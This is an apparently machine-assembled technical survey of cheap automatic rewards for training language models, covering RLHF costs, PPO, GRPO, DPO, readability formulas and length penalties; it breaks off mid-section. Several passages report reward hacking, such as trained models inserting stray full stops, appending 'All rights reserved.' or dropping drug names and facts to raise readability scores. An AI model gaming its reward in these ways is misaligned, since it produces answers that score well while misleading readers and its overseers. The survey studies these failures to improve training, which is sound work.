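# Cheap automatic rewards for training language models: reading-level formulas, length measures, safety classifiers and language-model labellers

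## What an automatic reward is and how it trains a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so one prompt can yield many different answers. In reinforcement learning, a function turns each finished answer into a number, the reward, and an update rule changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. An automatic reward is one that a program calculates without any person reading the answer.

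*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which every intermediate token receives a reward of zero and the answer receives a single score once it is complete. That score does not show which words contributed to it. If an answer scores well for its argument but also opens with a long preamble, the update makes both more likely. Training can separate the two only by comparing many answers, and only if the scores do not favour preambles.

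### Human preferences and their price

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives its reward indirectly from people's judgements. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples of the task. They then sample two answers to the same prompt, and annotators mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give the preferred answer the higher score. Its training loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as r₁ rises relative to r₂. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, using the reward model's scores, so annotators don't have to judge its answers during training.

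*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook which he has kept revising into 2026, describes how teams buy the comparisons. A typical contract runs for about six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches, and buyers discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. A contract of about $500,000 is considered small. The labels help most when the compared answers came from the policy itself or a closely related model, so a team that changes its model wants new labels. Lambert adds that many newcomers avoid buying labels and use automatic feedback or ready-made reward models.

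### Formulas, classifiers and labellers

The cheapest substitute for a human annotator is a formula in code. Readability formulas and length measures need only a few lines to count words, sentences or syllables and return a number. Similar programs can check that an answer has the required format or matches a known mathematical result. A ready-made classifier costs a little more to run. It is a model already trained on labelled text, for instance to detect insults and threats, and it outputs a probability that a developer can include in the reward with the sign reversed. The most flexible option is an LM labeller, a general language model given written instructions. It can compare two answers, so that its choices train a reward model just as human choices would, or it can score a single answer, with the score used directly as the reward.

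Developers often use several automatic rewards at once. Yang and colleagues list work that adds scores for length, format, style or readability to a main reward, a practice known as reward shaping. Each automatically computed score in the total is called a reward component.

Published cost figures cover different things and come from different years. Lee and colleagues used 2023 list prices to compare two GPT-4 calls for each pair of summaries, with the order of the summaries reversed in the second call, against Google Cloud's charge per fifty words for human annotation. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports costs in yuan for a labeller built on gpt-3.5-turbo. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid for labels on German TikTok comments, with a median length of 14 words, from both crowd workers and a commercial model. The nearest figure for a scoring model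 that a developer runs on rented hardware is in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), which assumes that one A100 graphics processor works through 1,530 examples in three minutes.

| Estimate | Human label | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, pair of summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF*, answers to one prompt | ¥6.3 per pair, three annotators | ¥0.32 for nine answers together |
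| Hakimi and colleagues, short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Lambert, preference label as of 2026 | $1 or more, at times over $10 per prompt | under $0.01 |
| *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, one sample | no separate measurement | $0.00013 |

Human labels cost about 11 times as much as automatic ones in the 2023 estimate, about 77 times as much for the TikTok comments, and at least 100 times as much on Lambert's figures. Hakimi and colleagues' human labels were much cheaper than Lambert's because they were yes-or-no classifications of very short texts. None of these sources gives a price for a readability formula, which needs no model and takes a fraction of a second of processor time.

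For example, a training run over 100,000 prompts with eight answers each needs 800,000 scores. These would cost $800,000 at one dollar each, $8,000 at one cent each, and about $107 at the price of the rented processor. Regardless of cost, a person could not return scores within a training step.

### From a score to an update

A reward of 0.7 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so the common algorithms subtract an expected reward from each reward and use the difference, called the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, gets the expected reward from an additional network, the critic, which learns to predict it. The update raises the probability of the answer's tokens where the advantage is positive and lowers it where the advantage is negative. PPO also limits the size of each step. It clips the ratio of a token's new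 probability to its old one to a narrow band around 1, so pushing the probability further in the favoured direction brings no additional gain. PPO takes a lot of computation because the model being trained has to keep generating new answers. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 iterations on a model of 10 to 20 billion parameters would take several weeks, even with modest batches.

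Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the clipping and removes the critic. As *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) sets it out, the algorithm samples a group of answers to one prompt and takes its expectation from the group itself:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation for tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the "workhorse" of training for reasoning.

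Many RLHF set-ups add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over answers that the policy samples, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by that of a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

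where β sets the price of drifting. Lee and colleagues give the reason for it: without the penalty a policy can wander into odd or low-quality language that the reward model happens to score highly. The protection has limits. The penalty charges for distance in any direction, so it slows a useful change as much as a harmful one, and a small habit of style may cost very little. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* also notes that many implementations of GRPO set β to zero. Clipping then limits the size of each step, but nothing in the objective pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

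Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches a similar goal without a reward model or sampling during training. The policy that maximises the penalised objective just given assigns each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β × log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the loss that would have trained a reward model becomes a loss on the policy itself. Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the reference model as the baseline for both.

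An automatic score can also be used to make training pairs for DPO. A program scores several answers, marks the best as preferred and pairs it with a lower-scoring one. According to Lambert, UltraFeedback, a large synthetic preference dataset, was built this way from ratings. Badrinath and colleagues consider pairs poorly suited to qualities such as reading level or toxicity, where a designer wants a controlled amount and annotators would have to relabel everything to provide it. Relabelling is much less of a burden when a program does it. But their other objection still applies, because a pair records which answer scored higher but not by how much, so a lead of 0.5 and a lead of 0.001 produce identical training examples.

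### Four equally good answers

GRPO can also lose the margin between scores, and this is easier to miss because the scores it starts from contain the margin. Suppose a policy gives a prompt four answers that a careful reader would find equally good, and the scorer returns 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The mean is 0.95 and every score lies 0.05 from it, so the standard deviation is 0.05 and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. If the scorer instead returns 0.950, 0.950, 0.951 and 0.951, the mean is 0.9505 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the advantages and the update are the same even though the gap between the scores is a hundred times smaller.

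The exact advantages depend on how the code calculates the denominator. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation by dividing by the number of answers, which gives advantages of size exactly 1 for both the large and the small gap. Dividing by one fewer gives about 0.87 for both. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator. If that constant were 0.0001, the advantages for the gap of 0.001 would shrink to about 0.83. If it were a hundred times smaller, they would barely change. The constant therefore shrinks advantages noticeably only when the reward differences are not much larger than the constant.

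Real differences in quality between answers protect much better against small scoring errors. If a scorer adds a meaningless 0.001 to one of two bad answers and one of two good ones, giving scores of 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001, the advantages are roughly −1.001, −0.999, +0.999 and +1.001. The extra 0.001 now shifts an advantage by 0.002, compared with 2 when the answers were equally good. Small scoring errors therefore have the most influence on prompts where the answers hardly differ in quality, and such prompts become more common as a policy masters its task.

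The effect of such an error over a whole run depends on whether it has a pattern. Suppose that in every group the two higher-scoring answers lead because of random scorer errors that no feature of the text predicts, so that the longer answers win on some prompts and the shorter ones on others. If we count +1 for each prompt that favours the longer answers and −1 for each that favours the shorter, the total after 10,000 prompts will typically be within a hundred or so of zero, because independent errors accumulate only with the square root of their number. If the scorer always gives the longer answers the additional 0.001, the total is 10,000, and every update has pushed the policy towards length. Even a much weaker pattern can have a clear effect in a long run. If a scorer favours the longer answers on 51 per cent of prompts, the expected total is 200 after 10,000 prompts, which is hard to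 tell from chance, but 20,000 after a million, where chance would account for about 1,000.

Random error is scoring error that follows no feature the policy could learn, and structured error is scoring error that recurs with a recognisable feature of the prompt or the answer. Random error still does some damage, because it wastes updates and makes training noisier. A formula that always gives the same text the same score can still make random errors in this sense, if its errors have no regular connection with anything the policy might write more or less of.

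Some structured error cancels out. If a classifier marks down every answer to a prompt about religion by 0.2, the group mean also falls by 0.2 and the advantages do not change. The error distorts training when it affects only some answers to a prompt. For example, if the classifier marks down answers that name a religion, the policy can raise its reward by giving vague answers that leave the name out.

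Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while synthetic preference data is less noisy but more systematically biased. This makes synthetic data easier to start with but more likely to leave unintended habits in the model. By the arithmetic above, human data may well be safer for long training, provided there is enough of it. The rule is loose, since Lambert also lists human biases that reach the final model, such as a preference for long answers and flattery. Experiments are needed to show which errors of LM labellers spread to the models they train.

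### Proxies and reward hacking

Both sorts of error can occur only when the reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a developer uses in place of the property they want. Average sentence length is a possible proxy for how easily a reader will follow a text. It is also a word-level (or lexical) measure, a score that a program can compute from surface features such as word length, sentence length or the presence of particular words. A content-level property depends on a text's meaning and its effect on the reader, such as whether it is true, whether the reader understands it, or whether it helps somebody cause harm. Shortening the sentences of a false explanation does not make it true. How well this distinction holds for real scorers needs testing, particularly for classifiers and LM labellers, which process whole passages but may respond mainly to a few words.

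Reward hacking means raising the reward without gaining the property that the reward was meant to measure. In a standard example, which Yang and colleagues retell in their survey, a boat-racing game's reward included points for collecting items along the course, and the trained agent circled a small area collecting the same items and never finished the race. They also report a result by Khalaf and colleagues for methods that steer a model's answers at the time of use. As these methods push the proxy reward harder, true performance first improves and later declines. A rising reward early in training is thus weak evidence about what will happen later.

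In language models the effect can be fairly mild. Lee and colleagues found that their trained policies often ended summaries with unnecessary full stops or spaces, which they tentatively attributed to reward hacking. They used a program to remove these symbols before showing the summaries to human evaluators. They had applied a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 throughout training. The extra symbols appeared whether the reward model had learned from human preferences or from those of a language model.

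## Reading level: readability formulas and what models learn from them

A readability formula uses counts of a text's words, sentences, syllables or letters to estimate how difficult it is to read. Most formulas combine sentence length with a measure of word difficulty. Many give the result as a US school grade, so a grade of 9 means that a typical ninth-grader, aged 14 or 15, should be able to follow the text.

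### Two averages and their weights

Rudolf Flesch published the Reading Ease formula in 1948:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text, and most prose falls between 0 and 100. The Flesch-Kincaid grade takes the same two averages and weights them differently:

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

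Ehara (2026) points out in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* that anyone who knows the two averages can convert one score into the other exactly. Using both scores in a reward therefore adds no information about the text beyond those averages.

The grade formula came from the US Navy. In 1975, J. Peter Kincaid and three colleagues recalculated three older formulas for enlisted personnel in a report for the Naval Technical Training Command. They gave 531 sailors at four technical schools a standard reading test and 18 passages from Navy training manuals. They then set the coefficients so that a passage's grade matched the reading ability at which the sailors understood it. The scale is therefore based on adults reading about their own trade. The manuals they read were written before the formula existed, so the writers could not have tailored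 the text to it.

The Automated Readability Index (ARI), which Smith and Senter devised for the US Air Force in 1967, replaces syllables with characters, which a machine can count without knowing how a word sounds:

ARI = 4.71 × (characters / words) + 0.5 × (words / sentences) − 21.43

Gunning Fog, SMOG and Dale-Chall differ mainly in which words they count as difficult. Fog adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with three or more syllables and multiplies the sum by 0.4. SMOG uses only the number of these long words per 30 sentences, multiplying its square root by 1.043 and adding 3.129. Dale-Chall combines sentence length with the share of words missing from a list of about 3,000 that most fourth-graders know. The list includes "grandmother" but not "ion", although "grandmother" has more syllables and so raises a Flesch-Kincaid grade more. A word list measures familiarity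 better than syllable counts do, but it still doesn't measure whether the text explains an unfamiliar word.

All of these are word-level measures, as defined earlier. They also allow trade-offs that a reader might not accept. Under Flesch-Kincaid, shortening the average sentence by ten words offsets lengthening the average word by a third of a syllable, so a text can keep the same grade while its vocabulary becomes much more technical.

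### Counting with textstat

Developers often use textstat, a Python library, to do the counting. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) uses it to compute eight formulas, which are the six above plus Coleman-Liau (also based on letters) and Linsear Write. The library also offers a consensus grade, which converts the results of several formulas to whole grades and returns the most common one. This may suit an editor who wants a single figure for a document, but it is an awkward reward. The grade can stay the same after a real improvement, yet move by a full grade when a trivial edit pushes one formula over a rounding boundary. Within a GRPO group, many answers will tie, and some of the remaining differences will come from rounding.

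Every readability formula depends on accurate counts. For English, textstat looks up syllables in a pronouncing dictionary and uses hyphenation rules for missing words, which are often the names of drugs, genes or products. In a 20-word answer, one miscounted syllable changes the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 0.59.

Sentence counts can be wrong by much more. Textstat's usual method ends a sentence at a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark and ignores fragments of one or two words. It counts a list of ten six-word items without closing punctuation as one sentence of 60 words, and sentence length alone then contributes 23.4 grades. With a full stop after each item, the contribution falls to 2.3. Decimal points and abbreviations cause the opposite error, because the program may end a sentence in the middle of "2.5 mg". Code is worse still, because its full stops don't end sentences and its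 long variable names count as difficult words.

These errors are systematic, so a model trained on such a reward could stop using lists, or punctuate every item, without making anything clearer. Removing code and treating list items as separate sentences before scoring would prevent the worst cases.

Readability scores are even less reliable for short answers. Adding one sentence break lowers the grade of a 20-word, one-sentence answer by 3.9, but that of a 200-word, ten-sentence answer by only 0.7. Ehara derived a formula for the score's sampling variation and compared it with repeated samples of words from 60 documents. Ehara's formula was accurate to about 3 per cent at 1,600 tokens but substantially understated the variation at 200 tokens or fewer. SMOG's designer calibrated it on samples of 30 sentences, far more than most chatbot answers contain.

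### From a grade to a reward

A grade needs converting before it can serve as a reward, since lower is better and the range has no fixed end. A simple mapping, which Badrinath and colleagues used in their Unified Preference Optimization experiment, is

r = min(max((9 − grade) / 5, 0), 1)

The reward is 1 for text at grade 4 or below, falls by 0.2 per grade above that, and is 0 at grade 9 or above. The instruction "The medicine lowers your blood pressure slowly, so you must take it each morning with water even when feeling better" has 20 words and 30 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 9.91, so its reward is 0. Replacing the comma with a full stop and starting a new sentence at "So" cuts the average sentence length to ten words. This lowers the grade to 6.01 and raises the reward to 0.60 without changing any words.

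Now insert "not" after "must", which turns the advice into its opposite:

| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 20 | 1.50 | 9.91 | 0 |
| Two sentences | 10 | 1.50 | 6.01 | 0.60 |
| Two sentences, with "not" | 10.5 | 1.48 | 5.92 | 0.62 |

The reversed instruction scores slightly higher. Adding a short word lengthens the sentence but lowers the average number of syllables per word, and here the second effect is larger. In the one-sentence version the first effect is larger, and "not" raises the grade by 0.11. Both changes are tiny compared with the effect of the full stop.

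The reward's limits at 0 and 1 also affect training. Once an answer reaches grade 4, the policy gains nothing by simplifying further, which helps prevent oversimplification. If every answer to a technical question scores above grade 9, the whole group earns 0 and GRPO receives no signal from this component, even if one answer is at grade 10 and another at grade 16. The prompts most in need of simplification may therefore contribute least at the start of training. A developer could widen the range of grades, but each grade of improvement would then earn a smaller reward.

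### How well the scores track ease of reading

Criticism of the grade as an evaluation metric predates most of the training experiments. In *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) manipulated the output of existing simplification systems and improved the grade dramatically with only minor changes in BLEU and SARI, two scores that compare an output with simplifications written by people. They recommended replacing the grade with the averages it is calculated from, reported as a description of what a system does.

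Cardon and Doğruöz tested whether readability measures agree with people's ratings, using two existing English datasets. One contains 600 simplified versions of 100 sentences, each rated by 15 crowdworkers for simplicity, fluency and preservation of meaning. The other contains 500 simplified versions of 100 Wikipedia paragraphs, with three raters each. Cardon and Doğruöz computed the eight formulas and 1,066 linguistic features, such as word frequency and vocabulary diversity. They then correlated the ratings with the values for the simplified texts and, separately, with the change in those values from the original.

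The correlations with rated simplicity were low. The strongest for sentences was with the change in the number of conjunctions, at 0.215. The strongest for paragraphs was with the change in word count, at 0.298, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in ratings. None of the eight formulas appeared among the ten strongest significant correlations with simplicity in either dataset.

Two features of the study weaken this result. The raters judged simplicity by impression and took no comprehension test. The texts were also all versions of the same 100 originals, so they covered a narrow range of difficulty, which depresses correlations. But a reward in GRPO is used on a similarly narrow range, since it must rank several answers to one prompt, and the formulas have little to recommend them there. Cardon and Doğruöz conclude that the field lacks a clear construct, meaning an agreed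 account of the property that simplification should increase. They also cite a comparison by Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in which Dale-Chall agreed best with human judgements of pairs of texts, ahead of GPT-3.5, and Flesch Reading Ease agreed worst. This gives some support to measuring difficulty with word lists rather than syllable counts.

Long documents remove the instability of short ones, and practitioners commonly take a stable score to be a property of the writing. Ehara examined what the score settles on. His analysis uses a topic model, which describes a document as a mixture of topics, each with its own probabilities for words, and he adds the end of a sentence to the vocabulary as a special token. Let e be the probability that the next token ends a sentence, and s the average number of syllables per token, with sentence ends counting as zero. As the document grows, its Flesch-Kincaid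 grade approaches

0.39 × (1 − e) / e + 11.8 × s / (1 − e) − 15.59

The first fraction is the average number of words per sentence, and the second is the average number of syllables per word. The topic mixture determines both e and s, so it determines the limit. Two documents with the same e and s receive the same long-run grade regardless of any other differences, such as the order of their sentences or whether the argument is coherent.

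The theorem follows from the law of large numbers and holds only under the model's assumptions, so Ehara also tested how closely real texts follow it. He inferred a topic mixture from the content words in the first half of a document and used it to predict the grade of the second half. Predicted and measured grades correlated at 0.779 across 500 documents in the Brown corpus of American English and at 0.884 across 3,021 much longer texts in the British National Corpus.

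A cruder predictor, the average number of syllables in the first half's content words, did nearly as well, with 0.784 on Brown and 0.845 on the British corpus. When a regression already included genre and that average, the topic model explained an additional 0.2 per cent of the variation on Brown, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 2.4 per cent on the British corpus, though the British gain disappeared in one of five fits of the model. The "topic" in the paper's title therefore covers genre and style as well as subject matter, and on Brown most of what it captures is word length.

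The grade may still measure readability despite this result. Ehara had no human judgements, and he notes that children's vocabulary may really make prose easier. But when the grade is used as a reward, answers about insulin or mortgages will tend to score worse than answers about dogs, however well written. GRPO removes most of that handicap by subtracting the group mean, but with the clipped mapping above, the handicap can push the rewards of whole groups to zero. Within a group, a policy can also gain by moving to a related subject with shorter words, for example by describing how a patient feels instead of what the drug does.

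### Shortcuts under a readability reward

In *Keep it Simple*, an early example of such training, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 medium, a small model even then, to simplify news paragraphs without example simplifications. Their method sampled eight versions of each paragraph and compared each version's reward with the average of the eight. GRPO, introduced three years later, makes a similar comparison but also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

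The Flesch-Kincaid part of their reward set a target drop in grade that depended on the original's grade. They estimated the targets from articles that professional editors at the publisher Newsela had rewritten for lower school grades. A paragraph at grade 10 should drop by 3.1 grades and one at grade 14 by 5.6. A second part compared how common the inserted and deleted words were. The total reward multiplied these two parts by scores for fluency and for coverage of the original's content, but it was zero if the text became too short or too long or named a person or place missing from the original.

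The researchers then removed components to see what each one prevented. Without the fluency score, the model began a story about a Mars rover with "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". It was inserting full stops, the easiest way to shorten a sentence. Without the content score, it wrote readable sentences but left out the number of days the rover had spent on Mars. The complete system avoided both faults in that example, although Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models still made factual errors.

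They also scored the results with Lexile, a commercial reading measure not used in training. The trained model lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade of all 500 test paragraphs but improved the Lexile grade of only 72 per cent. The human-edited versions had a lower Flesch-Kincaid grade in 87 per cent of cases and a better Lexile grade in 79 per cent. The model did better than the editors on the measure it was rewarded for but somewhat worse on Lexile, as one would expect if part of its gain was specific to the Flesch-Kincaid formula.

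Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, ran into similar problems with scientific abstracts. They used PPO to further train a version of Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, that had already been trained on about 3,000 pairs of abstracts and plainer "significance statements" from a scientific journal. In pilot runs, where ARI was the only measure of quality in the reward, the model began compressing abstracts, sometimes into a single sentence, and kept many of the technical terms.

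Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Accessibility Measures (RLAM), splits readability into two rewards with separate weights. One is the negative of the average sentence length. The other is the average logarithm of each word's frequency per billion words of English Wikipedia, which is 11.8 for "big" and 7.3 for "colossal". The weight was 4.0 for word frequency and between 0.05 and 0.2 for sentence length. With a weight of 0.2, shortening the average sentence by one word raised the total reward as much as increasing the average log frequency by 0.05.

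Wang and colleagues evaluated the models on 200 abstracts. Abstracts in their collection average an ARI of 18.9, which corresponds to postgraduate reading.

| Model | ARI | Words per sentence | Letters per word | Log word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 15.5 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 11.9 |
| Trained on ARI | 12.6 | 16.4 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| RLAM, sentence weight 0.05 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
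| RLAM, sentence weight 0.2 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 4.9 | 12.4 |

The models in the second and fourth rows have almost the same grade, but they reached it through different changes to the text, which the grade alone does not show. By ARI's coefficients, shorter sentences account for about 2.1 of the 2.9 grades gained by training on ARI, but only about half of the gain under RLAM with the larger sentence weight. With the smallest weight, sentences did not get shorter, and the improvement came entirely from the words. The figures also make the ARI run look better than it was, because Wang and colleagues reported a checkpoint from before training became unstable, as it did in every ARI run.

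RLAM also had a shortcut. Some rewrites ended with phrases such as "All rights reserved." or "(show more)", which reduce the average sentence length, and these endings became more common as training went on. Adding a three-word sentence to a text of 100 words in five sentences cuts the average from 20 words to about 17.2, which lowers ARI's sentence term by 1.4 grades. Textstat ignores fragments of one or two words, but it would still count a three-word ending. With a sentence weight of 0.5, the endings appeared within a few hundred training steps, and optimisation then collapsed.

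Training used a KL penalty throughout, with a weight adjusted between 0.15 and 0.25, but a short fixed ending adds little to the penalty. Wang and colleagues tried adding a reward component that responded to uneven word frequency between sentences, with limited success. In the end they chose checkpoints from before the problem became serious.

They checked the meaning of the rewrites in two ways. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context, was 0.62 to 0.64 for the RLAM models and 0.64 for the starting model. Three of the researchers also read the rewrites of ten abstracts closely and found no invented claims, but they had difficulty judging fine points. One abstract stated that zinc inhibits the outward movement of a channel's voltage sensor, and the model wrote that it stops the channel's parts from moving. A specialist would have to judge whether leaving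 out "outward" makes this false. No lay reader took part, so the study shows that the words became more common and the sentences shorter, but not whether the public understood more.

### Simpler answers and missing facts

In health advice, a lost detail can matter more than a difficult word. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RepQA*, collected 533 questions from public health sources, such as how to quit smoking, together with reference answers that nurses and public health specialists had reviewed. Their reward was

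r = −(α × |grade − 6| + β × medical terms + γ × trivial)

where "grade" is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, "medical terms" is the percentage of words found in a list of 2,058 entries from a Harvard medical dictionary, and "trivial" is 1 for an empty or pointless answer and 0 otherwise. The absolute value penalises an answer at grade 3 as much as one at grade 9. The list of terms catches short jargon that the grade formula would treat as easy.

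They trained three open models on a separate set of about 36,000 questions. They used both ordinary GRPO and a variant that distributes the reward over an answer's tokens according to where medical terms occur. To measure accuracy, they gave each answer to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to solve a multiple-choice question from that answer. This tests whether a language model can find the needed fact in the text, which doesn't show that a patient could.

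The variant lowered the grade by 41 per cent on average and the share of medical terms by 73 per cent. These gains look smaller when compared with the results of simply prompting the same models for plain language. The next table gives averages over all 533 questions, calculated from Qiu and colleagues' published results for four types of question.

| Model | Version | Grade | Medical terms | Accuracy |
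|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | Prompted | 6.0 | 3.5% | 77.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | Trained | 5.8 | 1.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 4.4 | 3.1% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained | 5.4 | 1.0% | 79.5% |

Prompting alone had already brought LLaMA to the target on average. After training, its grade was almost unchanged, but it used nearly half as many medical terms and gave 35 fewer correct answers. With prompting alone, Qwen's answers were at around fourth-grade level, well below the target. Training brought them back up towards grade 6, cut their jargon by more than two thirds and produced 29 more correct answers. A plausible explanation is that the target let Qwen write fuller answers, while LLaMA could raise its reward mainly by avoiding medical terms, but the published figures cannot confirm this.

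Qiu and colleagues conclude that accuracy often falls when readability training oversimplifies. In one of their examples, the trained model answered a question about cholesterol drugs by naming statins and merging the other classes of drug into one vague sentence. Each sentence may be true and easy to read, but a patient who takes one of the other drugs would not find it in the answer. A list of forbidden terms encourages such omissions, because deleting a drug's name and explaining it in plain words both reduce jargon, and deletion is easier. The examples of the complete reward in *Keep it Simple* suggest adding a component that checks how much of the required content survives.

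### Rewarding a range

Plain language does not suit every reader. In *Speaking at the Right Level*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2025) trained models to reply to health misinformation for people with low, medium or high health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information). They assigned each group a range of Flesch Reading Ease scores: 80 to 100 for low literacy, 60 to 79 for medium and 0 to 59 for high. The blood pressure instruction above scores 59.6 when written as one sentence, on the border between high and medium, and 69.8 when written as two, in the middle of the medium range.

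The reward for a score F in a range from L to R was

r = σ((F − L) / k) − σ((F − R) / k)

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss, and k sets how gradual the edges are. If the range is wide compared with k, the reward is close to 1 in the middle, about one half at either edge, and near 0 well outside. The policy therefore has a reason to move inside the range but none to make its text ever simpler. This component supplied half the total reward. The other half was a rating by GPT-4o-mini, which played a reader of the intended literacy level.

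Song and colleagues split 440 Reddit posts into training and test sets and trained three models with GRPO. They compared these models with two untrained set-ups, a prompt alone and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The trained models also used retrieval. The distances below show how many Reading Ease points the outputs fell outside the target range, averaged over the three literacy levels, so lower is better.

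| Model | Prompt alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and training | Factual accuracy, retrieval → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B | 2.74 | 1.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.66 | 1.23 | 2.06 | 0.87 → 0.90 |
| LLaMA 1B | 8.55 | 9.02 | 1.31 | 0.66 → 0.71 |

Training helped the smallest model most. Qwen's replies matched the target range less well after training, mainly those for readers with low literacy, although the paper's text describes the trained version as best on every measure. The other half of the reward may have caused the decline, since Qwen's preference ratings rose slightly. The high-literacy target was a weak test because it spans 59 points and almost all of the untrained models' replies already scored within it.

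Factual accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, rose in all three models after training, and Song and colleagues validated a sample of the verdicts with human assessors. They also recruited people at each literacy level to check the simulated readers' ratings, and found correlations between 0.61 and 0.68. This involved the intended audience more than RLAM or *RepQA* did. But the recruits rated how acceptable a reply seemed, and the study didn't measure what they had understood or whether they still believed the misinformation.

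### Readers against the clock

Laban and colleagues tested reading comprehension by showing crowdworkers short news articles, each in one of five versions: the original, the Newsela editors' version, or the output of one of three models. The workers answered five multiple-choice questions per article and had to resubmit until every answer was correct. After the researchers removed people who appeared to be guessing, 244 submissions remained.

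Readers of the *Keep it Simple* version took 142.6 seconds on average, a statistically significant 18 per cent less than the 174.0 seconds for the original. They needed about as many attempts (4.10 against 4.23). So a Flesch-Kincaid reward, combined with checks on fluency and content, can produce text that people use faster without making more mistakes.

Part of the time saved may come from length, since the model's versions were 13 per cent shorter than the originals. If reading time grew in proportion to length, readers would have been only about 6 per cent faster than the shorter length would predict. That adjustment is probably too large, because the correlation between length and time in the study was just 0.09. The Newsela editors' versions were 8 per cent longer than the originals, and readers still finished them in 163.3 seconds, though they needed more attempts, 5.10 on average.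 Laban and colleagues infer that good simplification can involve adding words.

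## Verbosity: measuring and rewarding length

As the Newsela articles illustrate, a word count is a poor guide to whether a text wastes its reader's time. Length is the number of tokens, words or characters. A text is verbose if a writer could delete words without the reader losing anything, and complete if it contains what its reader needs. A program can measure length exactly, but verbosity and completeness depend on what the text says.

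Suppose somebody asks how long to boil an egg. One answer is "That is a great question, and the answer really depends on many things. In general, you should boil an egg for about nine minutes." Another is "Lower it into boiling water. Six minutes gives a runny yolk, nine a firm one. Cool it in cold water to stop the cooking." Both have 24 words, so a reward that depends only on word count scores them equally. Cutting the first to "about nine minutes" would lose almost nothing useful, but the same cut to the second would remove the runny-yolk option and the advice on cooling. An answer can also be both verbose and incomplete, as the first is for anyone who likes a runny yolk.

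### Caps, penalties and targets

Much of the recent work on length rewards concerns reasoning models, which write long working before their final answer. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so the reward usually combines correctness with length. In the formulas below, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of tokens in the response, including the working.

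A hard cap of L tokens gives

r = c if n ≤ L, and 0 otherwise

Generation stops at L, so a sound solution that needed a few more tokens earns nothing. A linear penalty charges for every token instead:

r = c − λn

A common variant, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out, charges only correct answers. They earn 1 − λn, and wrong ones earn 0. A relative penalty compares the length with a reference m, such as the mean length of the group:

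r = c − λ(n − m) / m

Subtracting the group's mean length, m, has no effect of its own under GRPO, which already subtracts the group's mean reward. Dividing by m makes ten extra tokens reduce the reward more on a prompt with short answers than on one with long answers.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, reward closeness to a target length T that the prompt states:

r = c − α|T − n|

Their second formula treats T as a maximum and pays only for correct answers:

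r = c × clip(α(T − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

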